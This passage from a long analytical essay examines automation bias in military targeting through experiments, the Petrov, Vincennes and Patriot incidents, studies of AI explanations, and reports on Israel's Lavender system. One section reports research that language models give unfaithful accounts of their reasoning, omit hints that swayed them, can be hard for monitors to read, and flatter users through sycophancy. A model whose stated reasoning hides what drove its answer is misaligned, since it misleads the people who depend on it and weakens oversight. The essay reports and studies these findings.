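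Supporters of proven reliability can point out that Holbrook's participants went wrong because they had no genuine record of the robot's performance. They could not have known that it was guessing, and a note saying that it was right half the time might have prevented most of the problem. The evacuation is harder for these supporters to explain, since half of the people in it had seen the robot fail and followed it anyway. Knowing about a poor record evidently does not protect people who ignore it, so an army cannot just publish the figures and leave the crew to judge each direction. It would have to withhold directions that fall below the threshold.

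The chain-of-command view depends on the officer who gives the order having filtered out the machine's errors, but no experiment included an order from a superior. The West Point figures suggest that she will catch many of the errors if she has the picture and a few seconds, while the drone figures suggest that her approval may add almost nothing if she has only a list.

These experiments lend some support to Sparrow and Henschke's prediction that a machine's advice will come to work like an order. They don't support the moral case for letting machines lead, because the aircraft and drone advisers were designed to be right only half the time, which made refusal look wiser than it would with a good system. If the robot had been right 95 per cent of the time, the same tendency to give way would have raised people's accuracy, and those who held out would have looked stubborn.

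The advice's low accuracy also makes the experiments a poor guide to how often people would miss a good system's rare mistakes. People miss mistakes more often when automation is consistently accurate, according to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite. An analyst who has seen 200 correct nominations in a row may be less ready for a wrong one than a cadet who got wrong advice every few rounds.

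### Objectives and danger

The researchers knew the correct answer in all of these tasks: whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile, which of two symbols the image had carried, or whether a door led out. A direction to hold a crossroads until six has no such answer, so none of the experiments shows when people will depart from an objective that no longer makes sense.

An army could test this in a command-post exercise. It could give company commanders the same objective, tell half of them that it came from software and half that it came from a brigade commander, and explain the objective's purpose to only half of each group. Partway through, the situation would change so that the objective no longer served its purpose. The researchers would count how many commanders noticed the change, asked about it or moved, and how long they took. They would also need cases in which the objective only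 seemed to have lost its purpose, because abandoning a sound objective is also a mistake.

Participants in these experiments risked little by refusing or complying, since none could face a court-martial, lose a comrade or kill a real person. Real danger might make people more careful about a wrong strike, since even in simulation they seem to have been more careful when they thought the target was civilian. It might also make them less sure of themselves and so more likely to give way, as the least confident people in Holbrook's experiments did. Researchers could get closer to real conditions by filming soldiers using real systems on exercises, then rebuilding the same terrain and controls in a simulator where they can plant errors. This still would not reproduce the fear that an incoming missile is real, and the only evidence about the effect of that fear comes from crises in which nobody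 controlled the conditions.

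## Three crises in which people overruled or followed a machine

In 1983, 1988 and 2003, Soviet and American crews, unlike participants in experiments, had reason to think that a missile was about to hit them. They had minutes or less to decide how to interpret information from a computer system.

### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It then reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

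Petrov had reason to take the warning seriously. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down an airliner flying from Alaska to Seoul, killing 269 people, and it was on alert in case the Americans retaliated, according to *Army of None*, Scharre's book on autonomous weapons. But he also knew that Oko was new, and thought it was not ready.

A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, so each minute Petrov spent thinking left Soviet leaders a minute less to respond. He later recalled deciding after about five minutes. He told the BBC in 2013 that no rule limited how long he could think, but that procedure required him to go by the computer's readings, which showed an attack. Colleagues who checked the satellites' pictures saw no missile, but procedure gave their view less weight than the computer's readings.

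Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that nothing else confirmed the launches. He also cited a gut feeling. His first reason was the strongest because it drew on knowledge of an attack's purpose, which no satellite could supply. The lack of confirmation from ground radar was weaker evidence because radar could not have detected the missiles until they rose above the horizon.

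He was never certain, and 30 years later he put the odds at 50-50. Even at those odds, the gun crew's calculation supports what he did. Reporting an attack could not have stopped missiles already in flight, and a mistaken report might have started a nuclear war.

No missiles arrived. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for not filling in his log.

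The story became public only in the 1990s, and much of it depends on what Petrov remembered years later. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no country would have launched nuclear weapons based on a single system. *Army of None* introduces the episode with "the world almost ended", a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

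### USS Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The cruiser carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry into the downing of the flight. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) sets out the events almost second by second.

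Aegis tracked the airliner from 47 nautical miles away. Its tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily and sending one identification code, on Mode III, a channel that both civilian and military aircraft use. An operator with a separate device also picked up a code on Mode II, a military channel, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. That signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had aimed the device at the airliner as it took off, and unless he moved the aim by hand, the device kept receiving signals from the same area after the airliner had left. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague typed that label onto the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers.

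Rogers knew that Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and that intelligence staff had warned of an attack around the 4th of July. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. The crew had the airline timetable, but the flight left 27 minutes late. It flew inside a 20-mile-wide civilian air corridor, but more than 3 miles from the centre line that airliners usually followed. One officer stood up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

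Just over seven minutes passed between the radar's first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, and had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft came within ten miles. His ship's guns were firing at the boats throughout, one gun had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment across the control room.

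The rules of engagement made defending the ship the captain's first duty and did not require him to wait for the enemy to shoot. His superior agreed that he could fire but told him to warn the aircraft first. The crew sent repeated warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies. An airliner would not normally hear the military frequency, and the civilian warnings addressed an "unidentified aircraft" on a given course, which its pilots might not have recognised as themselves. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy talking to air traffic control to be listening.

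Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. In the last half-minute, his crew told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up, but it was at 13,500 feet and still climbing. He fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

The captain of USS Sides, which was about 18 miles away and not in a gun battle, had looked at the same aircraft and judged it harmless. It was not going to pass close to his ship, it was sending out no fighter radar signals, and he knew that F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships.

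The Navy disciplined nobody. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, censured the officer who had advised Rogers on air threats, but the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn.

### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had already made the same claim about the identification. The idea that the machine was right and the crew wrong goes back to leaks from Fogarty's inquiry, which Time reported in 1988 in *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

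Fogarty's findings support only part of this. Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but did not identify it as an airliner, so the crew had no correct identification to reject. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". One crew member entered the first classification, "unknown, assumed enemy", and another entered "F-14". The Mode III code was consistent with an airliner, but a fighter could have sent it too.

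The crew got the altitude wrong. The large screens could not display it in real time, so officers had to read it as a number on the small screens at their own consoles. The petty officer who reported the descent had the correct figure in front of him. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have read out the aircraft's decreasing distance as if it were altitude. Rogers's adviser on air threats could have checked the report by glancing at his own console, but he testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. There is little sign that he distrusted the computer; he relied too much on his colleagues.

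Some accounts put more of the blame on the system. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* says that Aegis changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and gave the old number to an American jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was supposedly told what the American jet was doing. Fogarty's timeline does show 4474 assigned to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, but one operator remembered its speed as 445. However, an airport's history page is a weak source for what Rogers asked, and the published timeline, which has many deletions, records no such question from him. Fogarty also concluded that the data link between the ships had not confused two tracks.

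The reviewers disagreed about whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis's data. Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was still unidentified and approaching, and had answered no warnings. But he too wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

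### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew thought their battery was the target.

According to the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, the battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had limited information about nearby aircraft. The Tornado did not answer an electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their procedures allowed them to fire in self-defence at a track that met the criteria for such a missile, and they did, killing both airmen. The board found the criteria were generic and had not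 been adapted to the threat from Iraq. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

The commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this failed on 2 April. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes that electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted them prepared, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the system fired by itself once a launcher was ready. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

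An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and a product of hindsight, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army had trained them to do.

Hawley traces the problem to decisions made long before. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile and shooting down the wrong object would matter less than missing a warhead. Patriot works in lower, more crowded skies. The mode also gave operators few chances to influence its decisions. Crews were initially instructed not to use it, but after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to depend on it. Hawley warned against this in 1992 and, he writes, "got nowhere".

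After the shootdowns, the general in charge of air-defence training asked how soldiers could stay vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley answered that the Army had trusted the system naively, not prepared its crews to supervise it, and not accepted that supervising automation is a different job from operating a weapon by hand.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* lists the shootdowns among the harms that automation bias has caused in the military. The term describes how the crew that shot down the Tornado behaved but doesn't explain why. Their orders and training seem to be the main reasons.

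### Army and Navy practice

CSET's study compares the Army and the Navy because Patriot and Aegis have similar capabilities. Each system can leave identification to the crew, recommend targets for the crew to engage, or fire by itself unless somebody stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The study also cites a 2005 review in which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. On an Aegis ship, several sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and Navy manuals include warnings that the equipment may be wrong.

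Kahn and colleagues conclude in the CSET study that an organisation's policies can lead its people to trust a machine too much, and that favouring human decisions does not prevent accidents either. The first conclusion is well supported, but the contrast with the Navy is less so. The training manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, and may reflect what the Navy learned from it. The manual also requires crews to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and it does not return the right identification signal, so sailors who distrust the machine may still shoot down an airliner by following the manual.

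Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, puts more weight on how the software was made. In *Machine Failing* (2024), he argues that contractors designed both systems with too little input from the people who would use them, and that by the time users could test a system, it was too late to change the basic design. On this account, software can pass every technical test and still work badly for its users. Hawley described an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already paid for it, so soldiers had to use it. Ding's argument also fits the Vincennes, whose display left out the one number that might have shown the crew their mistake.

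### What each view would have advised

| | People followed the machine | People overruled or disregarded it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine was wrong | The Tornado crew fired at a supposed missile. In the F/A-18 case, the system fired after an order meant only to prepare the launchers | Petrov reported a false alarm |
| The machine was right | None of these incidents | The Vincennes crew misread correct altitude data, though Aegis had not identified the aircraft |

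People who think operators should understand a machine's direction before following it would have asked Petrov to do roughly what he did, which was to look for evidence that did not come from Oko. They would also have told the officers on the Vincennes to read the altitude for themselves, which takes a second or two. Their advice would have been riskier for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the crew had no second source and might have died if it had held its fire against a real anti-radiation missile.

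People who trust a system only if it has proved reliable would have distrusted Oko, which had hardly any record, and trusted Aegis's measurements, which had one. They would have noticed that Patriot had earned its reputation against Scud missiles, which are very different from a Tornado jet. Iraq's air force did not fly in 2003, while the coalition flew tens of thousands of sorties, so even a low rate of false classifications could mean that many of Patriot's targets were friendly. Trusting only proven systems looks like the best advice for all three crises, but the Army also believed in 2003 that it was doing so. The advice only works if somebody checks that the system's record applies to the current situation.

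Under a strict chain of command, Petrov would have passed on the computer's warning and left the decision to his superiors. In the Gulf, the chain of command worked as intended, but Rogers's superior had no data link to check the reports from the Vincennes, so he gave his approval without independent evidence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed procedures their superiors had approved. A commander who reviewed those procedures before the invasion could have done more to prevent the shootdown than anyone in the control van with a minute to decide.

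People who favour trained judgement have to account for Rogers as well as Petrov. Rogers held his fire once, weighed several signs, and relied on an adviser who had served on the ship for five years. Neither man had the long practice with feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought expert intuition needs, because real attacks are too rare to learn from. Hawley thought the Army had never trained Patriot crews to exercise judgement at all.

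Sparrow and Henschke's argument for machine leadership applies only where software decides better than people, which nobody had shown for Oko or for Patriot in crowded skies. The Vincennes's computer had the right altitude, but software in command would also have needed to tell an airliner from a fighter, which Aegis could not do, and it would have started from the crew's label, "F-14".

### Why three cases cannot give a rate

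People remember these incidents because the outcomes were terrible or nearly so. Suppose operators overruled a system 100 times, and the system was right in 90 of those cases. Few people would hear of the operators' 90 mistakes if most only let a target escape, but the other ten decisions might become famous if they prevented disasters. Someone who knew only the famous cases would think overruling always helps, when it helped one time in ten. The table's empty cell is misleading for the same reason, since a crew that follows a correct direction rarely prompts an inquiry.

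Including other cases would change the comparison. In 1979, American computers reported a major Soviet attack after training data got into the live warning system, and the military began preparing to retaliate before officers established that the report was false. This would be a second case like Petrov's. In February 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the battery's software had grown while the computer ran for a long time without a restart. According to *Machine Failing*, technical specialists knew of the error and had written a fix, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. This case does not fit in the table because the system gave no direction for anyone to follow or overrule.

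Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in 2003, two of which were in fact the friendly aircraft. That is an error rate of 18 per cent, but with only 11 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The count also leaves out any occasion when a crew declined to fire, so it cannot show whether declining was wise.

To learn how often overruling helps, an army would have to log every direction, including those that people refused and those with unremarkable results, and then find out which were right. The database in the US Senate's draft defence bill would hold failures and near misses. This would help engineers find faults but not calculate rates, because the database would not include the total number of directions.

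## Whether explanations help operators decide

The large screens on the Vincennes did not show that the airliner was climbing, and a better display might have saved the plane. People who think operators must understand a direction before acting on it hope software can prevent such mistakes by explaining its outputs. But some kinds of explanation would not help the gun crew find an error.

### Four things a system can show

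Suppose the software could add something to each of the four locations on the crew's list.

An explanation can show how the program computed its output, for instance by highlighting the pixels that most affected the label "launcher". An engineer might learn that the program relies too heavily on shadows. The crew would learn little, because a program can use sensible features and still be wrong about a particular location. Wood's case against requiring explanations is mainly about this kind.

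The software could instead show the evidence behind the output, such as a drone picture and its timestamp. A picture with ambulances in it would let the crew see that the software had labelled a clinic as a launcher, just as the video let the security operator in Wood and Rebera's example dismiss a false alert. The picture has to be recent, and someone should be able to see the rest of the footage, since the software may have picked the one frame in which an ambulance looks like a launcher.

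The crew can use confidence scores to decide which location to check first, but not to learn what might be wrong with it. If the scores are calibrated, so that 90 per cent of entries scored at 90 are right, they also provide *p*, the probability the crew lacked. Neural networks often produce badly calibrated scores. Engineers can correct them using test data, but the correction may fail when conditions change.

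Finally, the software could state the purpose of the strikes, as a commander's intent does for an operation. The crew could then notice when the list was out of date, but still could not tell whether the third location was a clinic.

| What the crew sees | Would it reveal a clinic labelled as a launcher? | Would it reveal a real target with the wrong priority? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the software computed the output | Rarely | Only if it shows what the ranking depends on, and the crew knows the purpose |
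| The evidence | Yes, if it is recent and shows the right place | Not by itself |
| The confidence score | No, though a low score is a reason to check | No |
| The purpose | No | Often |

The crew needs to know both the evidence and the purpose, but knowing the evidence protects civilians better. Most experiments have tested the other two kinds of explanation, usually by adding an account of the software's reasoning to a recommendation.

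### Explanations that make people agree

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) describes the best-known early experiment. Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Everyone helped by the AI saw its recommendation and confidence score, and some also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that had most influenced the recommendation.

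On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People with the AI's help were right 89 per cent of the time without explanations and 88 per cent with them. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead made people about 5 per cent more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could easily see its errors.

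Results with newer systems have been similar. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications and was right 75 per cent of the time. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people accepted from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People rejected 40.0 per cent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

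Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, much as a target file might list drone and radio assessments separately. They accepted more of the right advice than the other participants (74.7 per cent against 69.8) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.8 per cent against 41.9). The change came from cars on which the two assessments agreed, while showing a disagreement had almost no effect. When the assessments agreed, participants who could see this rejected 25.0 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5 per cent for those who could not.

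Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that agreement between the two assessments did not indicate that the AI was right. Participants did not know this and reasonably took agreement as a sign that it was, since agreement between independent sources is normally good evidence. An analyst would make the same mistake if drone and radio assessments agreed because both teams had started from the same informant's tip.

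The results also show why average accuracy is a poor guide for targeting. For every 100 pieces of advice, showing the separate assessments led people to accept about 3.7 more that were right and 1.5 more that were wrong. That is a small improvement for someone buying a car. But if a mistaken strike does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the extra mistaken strikes do almost four times as much harm as the extra correct ones do good.

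Explanations can also draw attention away from what people are supposed to judge. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which people who received explanations looked more at the explanations and less at the shift plan. They liked the explanations but did not accept significantly more or less advice. Reading the software's reasons could similarly leave a targeting analyst less time to watch the video.

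In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people assessed claims with an AI's help. The type of explanation made no measurable difference to how much they over-relied on the AI, even when the explanation described the AI's uncertainty. Participants also reported using explanations less often when the AI was wrong (48.1 per cent) than when it was right (55.5 per cent), although they needed them most when it was wrong.

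### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, thought that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because checking them took as much effort as doing the task. They ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

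In small and medium mazes, seeing the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people accepted wrong exits less often when they saw the path, because tracing a highlighted line is much easier than solving a big maze. A written version of the path ("left, up, right") did not help. In another test, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit.

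People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This fits the conclusion of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

These explanations worked because they were also evidence. A line through a wall proves that the answer is wrong, but a picture of a decoy launcher looks like one of a real launcher. The blue line is even less realistic, because software that could always mark its own mistakes could have avoided making them. An army could still copy part of the idea by using a separate program to compare each target with the list of protected sites and outline any hospital it overlaps. The crew could check the outline in seconds, and the program would not need information about why the targeting software chose the location.

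### What reviews of the evidence found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as an operator does when approving or rejecting a target. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

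The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that used the same method for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

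This seems bad for human review of targets, because a crew with only coordinates is certainly in the weaker position. But the meta-analysis mostly measures average performance, and an army should care more about some errors than others. Suppose an officer reviews 100 nominations and rejects ten correct targets and two clinics. Her review adds a net eight errors. If striking a clinic is nine times as harmful as missing a correct target, she has still done more good than harm, because the two strikes she prevented count for 18 and the ten targets she missed count for ten.

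Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 newer papers and found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of the work.

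This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. The finding is exploratory, and it does not show that explanations help people catch the AI's errors, because if the AI is better than the people, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their results.

*Exploring Automation Bias in Human-AI Collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff. The paper recommends designs that get users to verify the output themselves.

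The effect of an explanation also depends on its format and on the user's experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which a wrong AI disagreed with a person's first choice. When the explanation was text, people with no experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for experienced people. When it was a bar chart, experienced people switched 59.0 per cent of the time. An army would therefore have to test a display on the people who will use it.

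Many of these experiments used online workers who had little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their own work. Serving analysts may therefore defer less than the figures above suggest.

### A language model's account of its own reasoning

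Language models can write a fluent paragraph about why a location is a target. Wood and colleagues note that companies advertise these models for producing briefings and narrative explanations. Palantir says users of MetaConstellation, its platform for combining intelligence from many sensors, can ask in plain English for clarification of an output.

A model generates an explanation of its answer the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the computation behind the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

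Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. When the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases, and that of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed account can still be misleading.

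Something similar could happen with the crew's second location. Suppose the model's stated reasoning cites tyre tracks and a heat signature, but the model called the object a launcher mainly because an old report in its input called it one. An officer who read that reasoning would think she had new evidence supporting the report, when the model was largely repeating it.

Written reasoning is more informative when a model cannot solve the problem without it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models in such cases had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a second system that read the reasoning. This may not last, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. An army that relies on reading a model's reasoning would have to test whether this still exposes errors in each new model.

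An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it points to something people can check. If the model cites tyre tracks, the officer can look for them in the image. If there are none, she has found an error. If she finds them, they are evidence whether or not they influenced the model.

### When a commander asks for confirmation

Language models also tend to agree with the person using them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) traces this partly to developers training models towards answers that people rate highly, since people often prefer answers that match their own views. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable, which the company blamed partly on the weight it had given to users' ratings.

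The problem extends to questions of fact. For *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues objected to chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The chatbots switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15 per cent of cases and from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44 per cent, so developers cannot simply train models to ignore objections. None of these studies involved military intelligence.

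Suppose a commander suspects that a building is an enemy headquarters and asks a model to confirm it. Half of her suspicions are right. If the model confirms 95 per cent of the right ones and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, a confirmation raises the probability that she is right from 50 to about 90 per cent. If it confirms 60 per cent of the wrong ones because it tends to agree with her, the probability rises only to about 61 per cent, although she would read the same confident paragraph.

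She can reduce the problem by asking what the building is without mentioning her suspicion, and by asking what evidence points the other way. A member of her staff could also ask the model, in a separate session, to confirm that the building is a school. If it confirms that too, she should disregard both answers.

### Designs that might work better

*Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several remedies researchers have proposed for people who use AI to make decisions, including presenting arguments for alternative answers and delaying the AI's answer. Both would fit military planning, where staff often compare several courses of action before a commander chooses one.

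Researchers have tested alternatives, with modest results. In some of their conditions, Bansal and colleagues also explained the AI's second choice, either every time or only when its confidence was low. People then agreed less often with uncertain recommendations, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A person can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. In planning, another danger is that all the options come from one program. If its map still shows a bridge that the enemy has destroyed, three plans may all depend on crossing it.

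Making people decide before they see the AI's answer has a better record. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). As Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise the results, people accepted less incorrect advice but also less correct advice, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An army that chooses software by asking soldiers what they prefer may therefore choose a design that helps them less.

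Deciding first also doesn't help people who have little to base a decision on. Holbrook's participants answered before the robot did, and they still reversed most of the answers that differed from the robot's. The gun crew could not give a first answer. This remedy suits the analyst with the footage, who could record what she sees at each location before the software shows its label.

Another proposal is for the software to warn users when an input is unlike anything in its training data, such as a vehicle under snow when every training picture came from the desert. This matters in war, Schraagen argues in *Bounded Autonomy*, because AI-equipped drones tested in peacetime are not robust enough for wartime conditions. He compares them to self-driving cars tested mostly in sunny California and Arizona.

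None of the experiments described here tested whether such warnings help people catch errors. If half of all inputs look unfamiliar in the first week of a war, analysts may start to ignore the warnings. An enemy will also try to make decoys look familiar, so the software may give no warning about them.

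## Whether human review holds up at wartime speed

Showing evidence on a screen helps only if the reviewer has time to look at it. The United States and Israel both maintain that a person approves every strike their software helps to plan, and no public evidence contradicts them. Critics dispute how thorough that approval is. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that outsiders can seldom establish what part the software played in a particular strike. Most public information comes from unnamed soldiers and officials, and their governments deny many of the claims or decline to discuss them.

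### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said that Lavender, a program that scores people on how likely they are to be militants, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. According to the officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that roughly 90 per cent were right. It then let staff treat the program's output as an order, without examining the raw intelligence. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

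If this is accurate, confirming that the target was a man could not catch most of the errors the officers described. They said Lavender had marked police and civil-defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The check would catch the last kind of error if the phone had passed to a woman, but it would never catch the mistaken marking of a policeman.

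If a tenth of the names were wrong, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure is not a death count. It also excludes people killed alongside a correctly identified militant. The officers said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, so even a program that never misidentified anyone could have led to strikes that killed mostly civilians.

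The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts must examine each target independently. The army may be able to settle the dispute over how many seconds analysts spend reviewing each target, because targeting software can record when an analyst opens a file and when she approves it. Publishing the average would reveal nothing about any target, but as far as is publicly known, the army has not done so.

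A Washington Post investigation in December 2024 focused more on the rules that commanders had set. People the newspaper interviewed said that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction before the war but only one once it began, and that some soldiers attacked without any. The military told the newspaper that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

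A rough calculation shows how much such a rule can matter. Suppose 90 per cent of Lavender's names are right, and a piece of human intelligence is nine times as likely to support a correct name as a wrong one. Of every 1,000 names that analysts approve with no supporting intelligence, about 100 are wrong. With one supporting piece, about 12 are wrong, and with two independent pieces, one or two are. Dropping the requirement from two pieces to one would multiply the error rate by about nine, even if the software stayed the same.

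The officers who spoke to *+972* also said that the number of names depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and that a broader definition brought in more police and civil-defence workers. A sample taken under the narrow definition would then be a poor guide to the error rate under the broad one. Kahn and colleagues doubt, in their West Point paper, that operators had only seconds to decide. But once a commander stops requiring corroboration, there is little reason for a longer review, so the two press accounts conflict less than they first appear to.

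### Maven in Syria and Somalia

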